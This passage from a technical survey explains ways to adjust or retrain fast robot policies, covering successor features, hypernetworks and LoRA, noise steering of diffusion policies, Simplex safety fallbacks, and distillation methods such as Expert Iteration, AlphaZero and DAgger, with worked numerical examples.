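The oldest method is *gain scheduling*, which is standard in aircraft control. A simple controller multiplies an error by a number called a gain. If a robot's hand is 0.2 metres from its target, a gain of 50 newtons per metre produces a push of 10 newtons, and a gain of 20 produces 4. The engineer tunes the gains beforehand for several conditions, such as different airspeeds, and stores them in a table. The controller then measures the current condition and looks up the matching gains, or interpolates between the nearest entries. The method fails in conditions outside the table. It can also fail when conditions change quickly, because the engineer usually tunes each entry as if its condition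 were constant.

A language model can make a similar adjustment to an objective. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 set the numbers in a reward of the form

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from some target $\psi_i$, such as a body height of 0.3 metres. The function $n_i$ turns that gap into a penalty, and $w_i$ is the penalty's weight. One call to GPT-4 expands the user's request into a description of the motion by filling in a template. A second call translates that description into code that sets the weights and targets. An optimiser then simulates possible movements, sends the best sequence to the robot and replans at every control step.

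Yu and colleagues tested 17 tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. Their system handled about 90% of the tasks, while a version in which GPT-4 combined ready-made skills handled 50%. The second figure is low partly because they supplied few skills. The four-legged robot had only three, for turning, walking and setting joint angles. Without the motion description, GPT-4 often rewarded an open drawer but omitted a reward for moving the hand to the handle, so nothing guided the optimiser towards it.

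The fast part of this system is an optimiser rather than a learned policy, so the experiment is a precedent for adjusting learned policies but not a test of doing so. The language model could adjust only the penalty terms that Yu and colleagues had written, and it could not make the objective change over time. On a real robot, they had to add a term for steady movement because the optimiser found manoeuvres the hardware could not perform. Later work also uses language models to write rewards for training a policy, which changes its weights permanently.

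### Successor features

The optimiser can pursue a new objective at once because it searches. A fast policy doesn't search, and one trained for a single reward normally has to train again for another. *Successor features* avoid this for rewards that share a common form. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, $r = \phi^\top w$. The value of an action under a policy $\pi$ then splits in the same way:

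$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. A network can learn them with the usual methods for learning values, treating each feature as a reward. They don't depend on the weights $w$, so when the weights change, the agent only has to multiply each successor feature by its new weight and add the products to get the action's new value under $\pi$.

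Suppose the dock robot can pass a table on the left (L) or the right (R), and its reward depends on progress and risk.

| Action | Expected progress | Expected risk | Value with weights (1, −0.5) | Value with weights (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| R | 7 | 1 | 6.5 | 5 |

With the first weights the robot goes left, and with the second it goes right. Going left brings 3 more units of progress and 3 more of risk, so the robot switches to going right when the weight on risk falls below −1. A reasoning layer could set that weight to −2 when the robot picks up a glass, and the behaviour would change at the next decision without retraining.

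An agent can also store predictions for several policies and combine them by *generalised policy improvement*:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

For each action, the agent finds the highest value that any stored policy would achieve after it, then chooses the action with the highest such value. Suppose the numbers above come from a hurried policy, and the robot also has a cautious one that would collect progress of 8 and risk of 1 after going left, or progress of 6 and risk of 1 after going right. With weights (1, −2), going left and continuing cautiously is worth 6, which beats the 5 for going right with the hurried policy, so the robot now goes left again. It repeats the comparison at the next step. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) writes the result as a single policy that takes a state and a weight vector as inputs.

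Barreto and colleagues prove that this combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy, in every state, up to a penalty for errors in the values. If each estimated value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, then

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

It can be strictly better than all of them when different policies are best in different states. But the penalty for errors in the values can be large. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.9, an error of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 2, which is more than the 1.5 difference between L and R under the first weights.

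*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) points out that the theorem doesn't require successor features, which are just a quick way to get the values it uses. But this shortcut assumes that the world still responds to actions as it did when the agent learned the features, and that the new reward is a weighted sum of those features. The weights must also be right, because the agent will pursue a badly chosen trade-off just as efficiently as a good one. The theorem compares the new policy only with the stored ones, so if they all do badly under the new weights, the new policy may too.

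A second theorem limits how far the combined policy can fall short of the *best possible* policy. Leaving out estimation errors, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature vector in one step and $w_j$ are the weights for which the agent has already learned optimal policies. An agent should therefore do well on tasks close to ones it has solved. In the table example, moving from weights (1, −0.5) to (1, −2) is a distance of 1.5. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the theorem then allows a shortfall of more than 30, several times any value in the table. It is more useful as a guide to which policies to store than as a promise about a particular task.

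Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms, where an agent collected objects whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps. Over 250 such changes, its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing old policies. But the agent kept learning after each change, so the result reflects both re-weighting and new training. A second experiment better isolates the effect of re-weighting. As a simulated arm trained to reach 4 targets, it also improved at reaching 8 others, for which it had no dedicated policy. The features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the arm had been learning predictions about the other 8 as well. No weighting of those distances could have expressed a different kind of objective, such as moving quietly.

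### Networks that change other networks

A third route changes the computation inside the policy. The lightest version is *feature-wise linear modulation*, or FiLM. One network receives a context $z$, such as an instruction, and outputs a scale and a shift for each internal signal $h$ of a second network:

$$h' = a(z) \odot h + b(z)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. If one signal responds to nearby obstacles, a scale of 2 doubles its influence on the rest of the network, and a scale of 0 removes it. FiLM can strengthen, weaken or offset the signals the network already computes, but it adds no new connections.

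A *hypernetwork* goes further and outputs the weights themselves. *MoEGen* (2026) traces the idea to work by Ha and colleagues in 2016. Because large networks have billions of weights, current hypernetworks usually output only a small correction known as a LoRA, or low-rank adapter. A layer that computes $W_0x$ then computes

$$W_0x + B^\top A x$$

where $A$ and $B$ are matrices with only a few rows each. Removing the correction restores the original network exactly, which makes this a re-parameterisation that can last until a reset.

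*Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) trained a hypernetwork to generate small added modules from a written description. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to LoRAs. Its hypernetwork takes an embedding of the task description, along with labels for the layer and the type of module, and outputs the matrices $A$ and $B$. A single pass generates all the corrections for a 7-billion-parameter model. They contain 3.4 million numbers, about 0.05% of the model's size. After training on 479 language tasks, the hypernetwork was given descriptions of ten benchmarks it had not trained on.

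| Method | Average score on the ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original model | 55.8 |
| Original model with the task description in its prompt | 60.6 |
| One LoRA trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3 |
| LoRA generated from the description | 67.7 |

The generated LoRAs beat the original model by 11.9 points, but a single fixed LoRA beat it by 10.5, so generating a separate LoRA for each description added only 1.4. On eight of the benchmarks, Charakorn and colleagues also compared them with LoRAs trained directly on each task. The directly trained LoRAs averaged 75.8, the generated ones 73.9 and the single fixed LoRA 71.9, so generation closed about half the gap between the fixed LoRA and the directly trained ones.

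The hypernetwork's training objective also matters. When Charakorn and colleagues trained it to copy existing LoRAs, it reproduced them well but failed on new tasks. They suggest this is because two similar tasks can have adapters with very different weights, so copying the weights doesn't teach the hypernetwork which tasks are related. Training it on the adapted model's performance avoided the problem.

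*vSFT* (2026) comes closer to a reasoning layer that supervises a policy. It uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights repeatedly during use, in response to a supervisor's spoken or written feedback. These updates are quick, but nothing ensures that the agent will then behave as the supervisor asked. The monitor's threshold may also need recalibrating, as after retraining.

### Steering through noise

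Many current robot policies generate an action by starting from random noise and refining it over several steps. In flow policies and some diffusion policies, these steps add no randomness, so the starting noise $z$ and the observation determine the action. One noise vector might produce a reach towards the sponge, and another a reach towards the bowl. Choosing the noise therefore steers the policy without changing its weights.

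*Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a small network to choose the noise that a frozen diffusion policy turns into a movement. The method, called DSRL, treats the frozen policy as part of the environment, so the small network's action is the noise vector and its reward comes from the task. DSRL only needs to send noise to the frozen policy and observe its output, so it works even when the policy's weights are private.

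Wagenmaker and colleagues steered a robot arm's policy that had put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 attempts. After about 40 practice episodes, it succeeded in 9 of 10. A standard reinforcement-learning method given the same demonstrations and practice never succeeded. They also steered π0, a robot policy with 3.3 billion parameters. After 80 episodes, it turned on a toaster in 18 of 20 attempts, up from 5. It put a spoon on a plate in 19 of 20, up from 15, a difference small enough to be chance.

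DSRL leaves the large policy frozen, but it still needs practice and a reward to train the small one, and it involves no reasoning. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, bring in a vision-language model. At each step, the model picks a rough direction for the hand or leaves the choice to the policy. A program turns the direction into a straight-line motion $a_1$, and the system runs the policy's refinement *backwards* to find noise that would produce something similar:

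$$a_{t-h} = a_t - v_\theta(a_t, t \mid o)\,h$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the change the policy would make at stage $t$, and $h$ is the step size. Running the refinement forwards again from that noise gives a motion in roughly the same direction, but adapted to the scene. For instance, if the gripper is above a bowl, the motion tends to dip towards the bowl.

This adaptation depends on numerical error. With infinitely small steps, the forward run would return exactly the crude motion that went in, and Tang and colleagues found that executing the vision-language model's crude motions directly lowered performance overall. With ten steps, the errors shift the motion towards what the policy would normally do. This works well in their tests, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to work for every policy or step size.

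They examined 42 simulated tasks on which the policy alone succeeded at most once in 50 attempts. Steering with directions from the vision-language model raised success by at least 10 percentage points on 11 of them, while two earlier steering methods did so on 4 and 3. On real robots, Tang and colleagues raised success by an average of 60 points over six tasks, but they did so with a small noise network that copied ten successful runs per task in which people, not the model, had chosen the directions.

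The vision-language model can still help even when it rarely succeeds. On ten especially hard tasks, DSRL alone reached about 30% success. Adding just one successful steered run to its training data led to much higher success, although finding that run could take more than 50 attempts.

Steering can also push the noise too far. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) reports that DSRL can choose extreme noise vectors, which are associated with unstable actions and worse performance. This is plausible because of how long random noise vectors usually are. π0 generates 50 future actions of 32 numbers each, so its noise has 1,600 entries. A random vector of that size nearly always has a length close to 40, and the policy's training included almost no vectors of other lengths. A vector of length 100 is therefore out of distribution even when the camera image is familiar.

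Having so many entries also makes the search harder. According to *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026), DSRL fails on large action spaces unless it repeats one noise pattern across all the future actions, which removes variation over time. The paper proposes the much simpler approach of searching for one fixed noise vector that works well whatever the robot observes. This needs no additional network, but it can't adapt the noise to the situation.

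### What adjustment can reach

All four routes are limited to behaviour that the system can already produce. A language model can't weight a penalty term that nobody wrote, and no noise vector can make a policy output a grasp outside its range. *LoRN* (2026), which also steers through noise, acknowledges that steering can't directly teach a frozen policy a missing skill. Hypernetworks have the widest range because new weights can produce new actions, but they are reliable only for corrections like those they learned to generate.

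It is hard to tell in advance whether steering can produce a behaviour, and the frozen policy's success rate is a poor guide. Wagenmaker and colleagues tried DSRL on ten simulated tasks using only recorded data. The frozen policies succeeded at most 3% of the time on each. After steering, success reached 93%, 88% and 53% on three tasks that involved moving objects, but stayed at 0% in a giant maze and on one of the puzzles. On the three object-moving tasks, the frozen policy could evidently produce the right actions, but seldom enough of them in a row.

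A reasoning layer could use this when deciding whether to train. Adjustments are quick to try and easy to undo, so it makes sense to try them first and train if none works. But a failed search is only weak evidence that the policy lacks the skill. The analysis in *LoRN* shows why a small set of noise patterns can contain good ones, but not how easily a learner would find them.

### Switching between controllers

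Frequent adjustment is also dangerous because switching between two stable controllers can produce an unstable system. Suppose a robot has a position error $x$ and a heading error $y$. At each step, controller A turns $(x, y)$ into $(2y, 0)$ and controller B turns it into $(0, 2x)$. Either one alone removes both errors within two steps from any starting point. But if the robot starts at $(0, 1)$ and alternates between A and B, the errors go to $(2, 0)$, then $(0, 4)$, then $(8, 0)$, doubling at every step. Each controller removes one error by temporarily creating the other, and the switch happens before it can remove the error it created.

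The usual remedy is a *dwell time*, a minimum period for which each controller must stay active. A dwell time of two steps is enough here. More generally, suppose that $t$ seconds after a switch, each controller keeps the error to at most $Ce^{-\lambda t}$ times its size at the switch, where $C$ allows for a temporary increase. The error then shrinks from one switch to the next if the dwell time is longer than $(\ln C)/\lambda$, which is about 1.6 seconds when $C = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$ per second. Engineers can calculate $C$ and $\lambda$ for simple controllers, but rarely for a large neural network.

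The same problem can affect successor features. If the reasoning layer's estimate of the correct risk weight wavers around −1, the robot may keep switching which side of the table it heads for. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes fixed weights. To reduce the switching, the robot could keep to each choice for a minimum time, or switch to going right only when the weight falls below −1.2 and back only when it rises above −0.8.

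A dwell time is dangerous if the active controller is about to cause a crash. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, guarantees a fallback for such emergencies. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, to gain the features of the first while keeping the safety of the second. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides based on Sha's, shows three parts: the complex controller, a simple fallback, and a safety check that decides which one acts.

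For the dock robot, the fast policy would be the complex controller, and the fallback could be a braking routine. Suppose the robot moves at no more than 1 metre per second, and engineers have verified that it can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It then stops within $1^2/(2 \times 2) = 0.25$ metres. If the safety check runs every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel another 0.1 metres between checks. The check must therefore switch control to the braking routine whenever an obstacle is within 0.35 metres. Beyond that distance, the robot is in the safe region, where the fallback can still prevent a collision whatever the fast policy does next.

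This check is easier to trust than a monitor that predicts failure, because it depends on the robot's speed and the distance to the obstacle but not on how the fast policy works. A reasoning layer can re-weight, steer or retrain the policy without verifying the brakes again. But the guarantee depends on accurate numbers. On a wet floor where the robot brakes half as hard, it needs 0.5 metres to stop, so handing over at 0.35 metres is too late.

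The fallback also protects only against the failures it was built for. If the fast policy keeps steering towards the same table, the brakes will stop the robot every time, and it will never reach the dock. The policy has to steer differently, and if no available setting makes it do so, it needs further training.

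## Training the fast policy on the reasoning layer's solutions

The dock robot's planner can already find a way round that table. Each plan lists states with a good action for each, and an engineer can train the fast policy to reproduce those actions, which is called *distillation*. After enough examples, the fast policy can follow similar routes without the slow planning. If the fast policy also helps guide the planner's search, a better policy improves the next search, and the two can improve each other for many rounds.

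### Expert Iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber named this loop Expert Iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with stones. Their slow process, the *expert*, is a tree search that simulates 10,000 games from a position, concentrating on the moves that have done well so far, and then plays the move it tried most often. The fast policy, the *apprentice*, is a neural network that gives every move a probability in a single pass. Each round has four steps.

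1. The apprentice plays against itself, and the program collects positions from these games.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it tried each move.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict those frequencies.
4. The new apprentice goes into the search, which makes a stronger expert for the next round.

If the search tried move $a$ in $n(s,a)$ of its $n(s)$ simulations from position $s$, the training loss in step 3 is

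$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \log \pi(a|s)$$

A simpler loss would use only the move the expert chose. Anthony and colleagues tried both losses, and both networks failed to predict the expert's top move about 47% of the time. But the network trained on move frequencies was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games against the other. When two moves are about equally good, the search splits its simulations between them, so the frequency-based loss barely penalises the apprentice for confusing them.

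In step 4, the search adds a bonus to the score of each move:

$$w\,\frac{\hat\pi(a|s)}{n(s,a)+1}$$

The bonus is largest for moves that the apprentice rates highly, and it shrinks as the search tries them, so simulated results can outweigh a poor suggestion. With these bonuses, the search beat the plain version in 97% of games. Running the network halved the search's speed, but this lost far less playing strength than the bonuses added, since a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original plain version.

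Anthony and colleagues also compared Expert Iteration with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes moves more likely if they came from games the network won. Both started from the same network, and over five runs Expert Iteration learned stronger policies in less time. They measured time in network evaluations, which leaves out the rest of the search's work, so the computing budgets didn't fully match. *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow*, a companion article, suggests that Expert Iteration did better because a move recommended by the search has held up against many possible replies, while a move in ordinary self-play only has to beat one opponent.

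The final program, apprentice and search together, won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, an earlier champion, when each ran 10,000 simulations per move.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied to chess, shogi and Go, runs the same loop on a much larger scale. Its network takes a position $s$ and outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$, which estimates the final result. The search uses $\mathbf{p}$ to decide which moves to explore and $v$ to judge the positions they lead to. The share of simulations for each move gives a second set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol\pi$, and the program draws its move from these. When the game ends with result $z$ (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, 1 for a win), the network trains to minimise

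$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol\pi^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ moves the value towards the actual result, and $-\boldsymbol\pi^\top \log \mathbf{p}$ moves the network's probabilities towards the search's probabilities. The last term discourages large weights. The latest network guides the search in the next games.

Suppose the network gives moves A and B 50% each, and the search spends 70% of its simulations on A and 30% on B. The loss pushes the network's score for A up and its score for B down, in proportion to the 20-point gap. If the network later outputs 70% and 30%, and the search returns the same split, the gap is zero and the policy learns nothing more from that position. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies AlphaZero and Expert Iteration as forms of policy iteration, in which the search improves the policy by looking several moves ahead and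 the network generalises the improvement to other positions.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 chips to generate AlphaZero's training games and 64 chips of a newer type to train its networks, so most of the hardware went into producing solutions. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of 100 games against it. AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. These results are for the network and the search together, so they don't measure how well the network would play alone.

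The training positions also come from games the search played, whereas in Expert Iteration they come from the apprentice's games. A network playing alone would make mistakes that the search avoids, and would then reach positions it had rarely trained on. This isn't a problem for a chess program that always searches, but it could be a serious one for a robot whose fast policy acts alone most of the time.

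### Why the examples should come from the policy's own states

The simplest way to distil a planner is *behaviour cloning*, in which the student trains on states from the teacher's own runs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how small errors can grow. Suppose the student picks a different action from the teacher with probability $\epsilon$ in states that the teacher visits, over $T$ steps that each cost between 0 and 1. One mistake can take the student somewhere the teacher never went, where it has no examples and may do badly on every remaining step. A mistake at step $t$ can therefore cost up to $T-t+1$, and adding up over all the steps gives about $\epsilon T^2/2$. The general bound on the expected total cost $J$ is

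$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the student and $\pi^*$ is the teacher. This is a worst case, but there are tasks that come close to it.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the student act and asks the teacher what it would have done in each state the student reached. The student trains on these answers along with all the earlier ones, then acts again. For the best policy produced in any round, the bound is

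$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With $T=100$, $u=5$ and an error rate of 0.1% in both formulas, behaviour cloning could add up to 10 to the total cost, and DAgger could add up to 0.5 plus a constant.

This improvement depends on the teacher being able to recover from the student's mistakes. If a robot pushes a box into a corner and can't get it out, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears. $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on *all* the states visited in training. These are more varied than the states the teacher visits, so $\epsilon_N$ may well be larger than $\epsilon$. The proof also assumes about $uT$ rounds, unlimited data in each, and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

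In their kart-racing experiment, more laps from a human driver didn't help the behaviour-cloning student, because the laps were all alike and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, the student stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In their Super Mario Bros. experiment, the teacher was a planner that could simulate the game exactly. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a student that ended up right against an obstacle had no example to copy and often stayed stuck. Students trained with DAgger reached such places during training and learned to get out. They did slightly better when the planner took some of the actions in the early rounds, covering 3,030 units per stage instead of 2,980. This was probably because the planner freed Mario when he was stuck, so the students saw a wider range of states.

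Later theory has narrowed the case for DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning can also achieve a loss that grows only linearly with $T$. The result assumes that the teacher is deterministic, that the student uses the same network at every step and is trained to minimise the log-probability loss, and that some setting of that network reproduces the teacher exactly. With $n$ demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, the chance that the student departs from the teacher anywhere in an episode is then about $\log|\Pi|/n$, however long the episode is. A departure adds at most $T$ to the loss, so the expected loss is about $T\log|\Pi|/n$. They also show that under these conditions, asking the teacher about the student's own states can't improve on this bound without further assumptions.

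Fast policies often don't meet the condition that the student can reproduce its teacher, because engineers keep them small. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) covers students that can't represent their teacher. Their error can grow with the length of the sequence, and the paper argues that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to do much better in the worst case. It leaves open whether querying the teacher interactively would avoid the problem. Foster and colleagues themselves expect interaction to have practical benefits that current theory is too coarse to capture. For a small policy with a planner as its teacher, DAgger still looks like the safer choice, especially since a planner can label any state without taking up a person's time.

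Expert Iteration without step 4 is essentially DAgger. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues started with 100,000 positions and added three batches of 100,000 from the apprentice's own play, which raised the apprentice's strength by 120 Elo points. This also quadrupled the data, so we can't credit all of the gain to where the positions came from. The resulting network does no search, but it won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it had copied. At first, its best move differed from that search's in nearly half of all positions, so most of those differences can't have mattered much.

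### Letting uncertainty choose the examples

Labiosa and Hanna put a similar loop inside their learned switch between reacting and planning. Whenever the switch calls the planner, the system stores each state and planned action in a buffer of up to 10,000 examples. After every 2,048 steps of experience, the four networks that make up the fast policy train to imitate these examples. The switch keeps learning too. They ran this in Box Push, DoorKey and Maze, and left out the other two environments because of the computation required.

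In all three environments, the switch eventually chose the fast policy every time. Disagreement among the four networks fell to a low level, as expected if they had learned the planner's solutions. The switch also determined what training data was collected, without a separate component for selecting it. It called the planner mainly in states where the fast policy was uncertain, so the buffer filled mostly with those states, and new examples stopped arriving once the planner was no longer needed. Labiosa and Hanna describe this as a curriculum that also avoids overtraining on familiar tasks.

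The dock robot's alarm triggers 67 plans in 1,000 episodes, and each plan supplies 10 examples. Of these 670 examples, 180 (27%) come from unfamiliar layouts, compared with 2% if the robot planned in randomly chosen episodes. But the monitor also misses 2 unfamiliar layouts. If it always misses the same kinds of layout, the fast policy never gets examples of them and continues to need 100 steps on each. Even if training fixed all the other layouts, the robot would average about 10.2 steps per episode. Planning on every alarm already lowers the average to 10.5, which removes most of the original 1.8-step shortfall without any training.

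The experiment is good evidence that a policy trained on the planner's solutions can replace the planner on a limited set of tasks. Each environment normally has only 20 tasks, so the policy may have become fully reactive by memorizing them, and Labiosa and Hanna don't report how it does on new ones. They also don't compare uncertainty-based selection with an equal number of planner calls in randomly chosen states, so a fixed rule for when to call the planner might have trained the policy just as well.

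### Distilling language models

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models that improve their answers through extra steps, such as rewriting a question before answering it. They ran the slow method several times on unlabelled questions, kept the consistent answers, and trained the model to give them without the extra steps. For several of the slow methods, the distilled model answered better than the original fast model and used less computation than the slow method.

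Training the fast policy on the reasoning layer's solutions failed for chain-of-thought reasoning on mathematics problems, as The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models* reported. This may be because a hard calculation needs more sequential steps than the network can perform before it has to answer, in which case more training examples wouldn't help.

Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Thinker*, let the fast mode keep some working. Their training task has four stages, all done by one model:

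- **Fast answer:** the model answers within 1,000 tokens and earns a reward if it is right.
- **Verification:** it judges whether that answer is correct, with up to 6,000 tokens.
- **Slow answer:** if the fast answer was wrong, it tries again with another 6,000 tokens.
- **Summary:** if the slow answer is right, it condenses the reasoning into 1,000 tokens.

The summary stage is where distillation happens. Its reward is

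$$R = \delta + c \log P(m \mid q)$$

$\delta$ is 1 if the summary $m$ reaches the same answer as the slow reasoning and 0 if it doesn't. $P(m \mid q)$ is the probability that the model would write this summary given only the fast prompt $q$, and $c$ sets its weight. Without the second term, the model could earn the reward by stating only the answer, which would not teach the fast mode how to find it.

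Chung and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the model writes one answer and is rewarded if it is correct. Each training run took about a week on the same amount of hardware. On a set of mostly mathematical benchmarks, a model that had already trained on long reasoning averaged 51.0% with their method and 45.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning. A model that hadn't averaged 27.3% and 25.6%. The second model's fast mode scored 25.2%, close to the result of ordinary training. But the fast mode is trained with rewards for its own answers as well as on summaries, so these figures don't show how much of its accuracy came from distillation. Both models have only 1.5 billion parameters.

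Much work from 2026 brings DAgger's approach to language models as *on-policy distillation*. The student writes an answer, and a stronger teacher computes its own prediction for every token, given what the student has written so far. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the loss for an answer of $N$ tokens as the average of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(\pi_i^T, \pi_i^S)$$

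over questions and student answers, where $D$ measures the difference between the two models' predictions at position $i$. A simpler version, which *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) uses as a baseline, rewards each token by the teacher's log-probability for it minus the student's. If the student gave its token a probability of 0.25 and the teacher would have given it 0.5, the reward is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. If the teacher would have given it 0.05, the reward is about −1.6. The student therefore gets a separate signal for each token, whereas a single reward for the final answer, as *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out, can't tell which tokens made the difference.

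Researchers do not fully agree on how far to trust a teacher in the states a weaker student reaches. According to *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), students drift into situations where the teacher's supervision becomes unreliable. The paper proposes drawing the training answers from a blend of student and teacher, much as Ross and colleagues let the planner take some of Mario's actions.

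*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested this explanation on agents that work through long tasks. It let the teacher take over from late states where the untrained student and the teacher disagreed most. The teacher could still finish tasks, and in every environment it did better than the student had done from the same states. In DAgger's terms, many of the student's mistakes were recoverable. But a teacher that can recover may still give poor advice if it only scores the student's next token, because recovery can take a whole sequence of actions that the student never tries. This is a reason to collect the teacher's complete solutions from the student's states, which a planner provides anyway.

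### What can stop the loop from working

A student may be too small to reproduce its teacher's solutions. Anthony and colleagues mention earlier work on Atari games in which a network trained on 800,000 moves chosen by a search still played far worse than the search. A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily help. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "learnability gap", where small models learn more from short reasoning by smaller teachers than from long reasoning by large ones. Engineers should therefore choose a teacher by how well the student performs after training, which may mean using a simpler planner than the best one available.

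A different problem arises when the teacher has information the student lacks. Suppose the dock is behind one of two closed doors, with equal probability, and the planner is told which. It goes straight there in 10 steps. The fast policy observes two identical doors, so the best it can learn by copying is to pick one at random. If a wrong guess adds 20 steps, it averages 20 steps. Looking through a window first would take 2 steps and bring the average down to 12. But the planner never looks, because it already has the dock's location, so the fast policy can't learn to look by imitating it, no matter which policy generated the training states.

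Language-model teachers often have extra information too. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) lists correct outcomes, verified answers and feedback from the environment as examples. Lacking this information is less of a problem for a student in mathematics, where it can learn to derive the answer from the question, than when it has to find the dock from a picture of two closed doors, which doesn't show where the dock is.

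Training on new examples can also make a policy *forget*, because it changes weights that the old behaviour depends on. Labiosa and Hanna's method runs this risk because its buffer holds mostly states where the fast policy was weak. DAgger guards against forgetting by keeping every example. In Hex, keeping all the data worked slightly better than keeping only the most recent 243,000 moves. AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network only when a new one beat it by a set margin. Its successor, AlphaZero, dropped this test and used the latest network.

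Labiosa and Hanna tested a fast policy that improves, but not one that gets worse through forgetting or lack of capacity. In principle their system could correct itself, because a rising uncertainty score would bring back the planner, whose solutions would refill the buffer. But the score may not rise if all four networks forget the same thing.

Errors in the world model can become permanent in a similar way. AlphaZero's search avoided this problem because it had the exact rules of each game, and Labiosa and Hanna's planner avoided it because it had a perfect model. Suppose the dock robot's model treats a thick rug as ordinary floor. The planner will route the robot over the rug, and the fast policy will learn to do the same. As the networks come to agree on the bad route, the uncertainty score falls and the planner runs less often, so even a later correction to the model might not reach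 the fast policy. Keeping only consistent solutions, as Yu, Xu and colleagues did, won't help, because a planner with a wrong model can make the same mistake every time. Checking results is safer. Thinker's summary stage uses only slow answers that match the known solution, and a robot could keep only the plans that took about as long to carry out as predicted.

Finally, the loop can improve the policy only if the slow process finds better actions than the policy would. Anthony and colleagues point out that the expert's strength limits how good the next apprentice can be. When the search merely repeats the network's preferences, AlphaZero's policy loss provides no further correction. This may happen because the policy is optimal or because the search is too shallow to find its mistakes, and the loss looks the same in both cases. Distilling a slow process that is worse than the policy makes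 the policy worse. In Box Push, short plans did worse than never planning, so copying them could have harmed the policy. A deeper search may restart progress, and so may harder problems on which the search can still find better actions that the policy would miss.

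## Choosing which tasks the fast policy practises

Harder problems restart progress only if the policy can learn from them, and the problems it can learn from change as it trains. Labiosa and Hanna's system produced practice material as a by-product of planning, whereas a *teacher* chooses it deliberately. The teacher may be a formula, a small network or a language model, and the sequence of tasks it sets is the student policy's curriculum.

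### The teacher's decision problem

Choosing tasks is a decision problem in which the student takes the place of the world. The state is the student's current competence, the action is the next task or batch of tasks, and the reward is how much the student improves afterwards. If $J(\pi)$ is the student's average performance on the tasks that count, the teacher tries to maximise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[J(\pi_{t+1}) - J(\pi_t)\big] = J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_0)$$

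The intermediate terms cancel, so only the student's final performance matters. The best choice can therefore be a task that brings no immediate improvement but makes a later task learnable.

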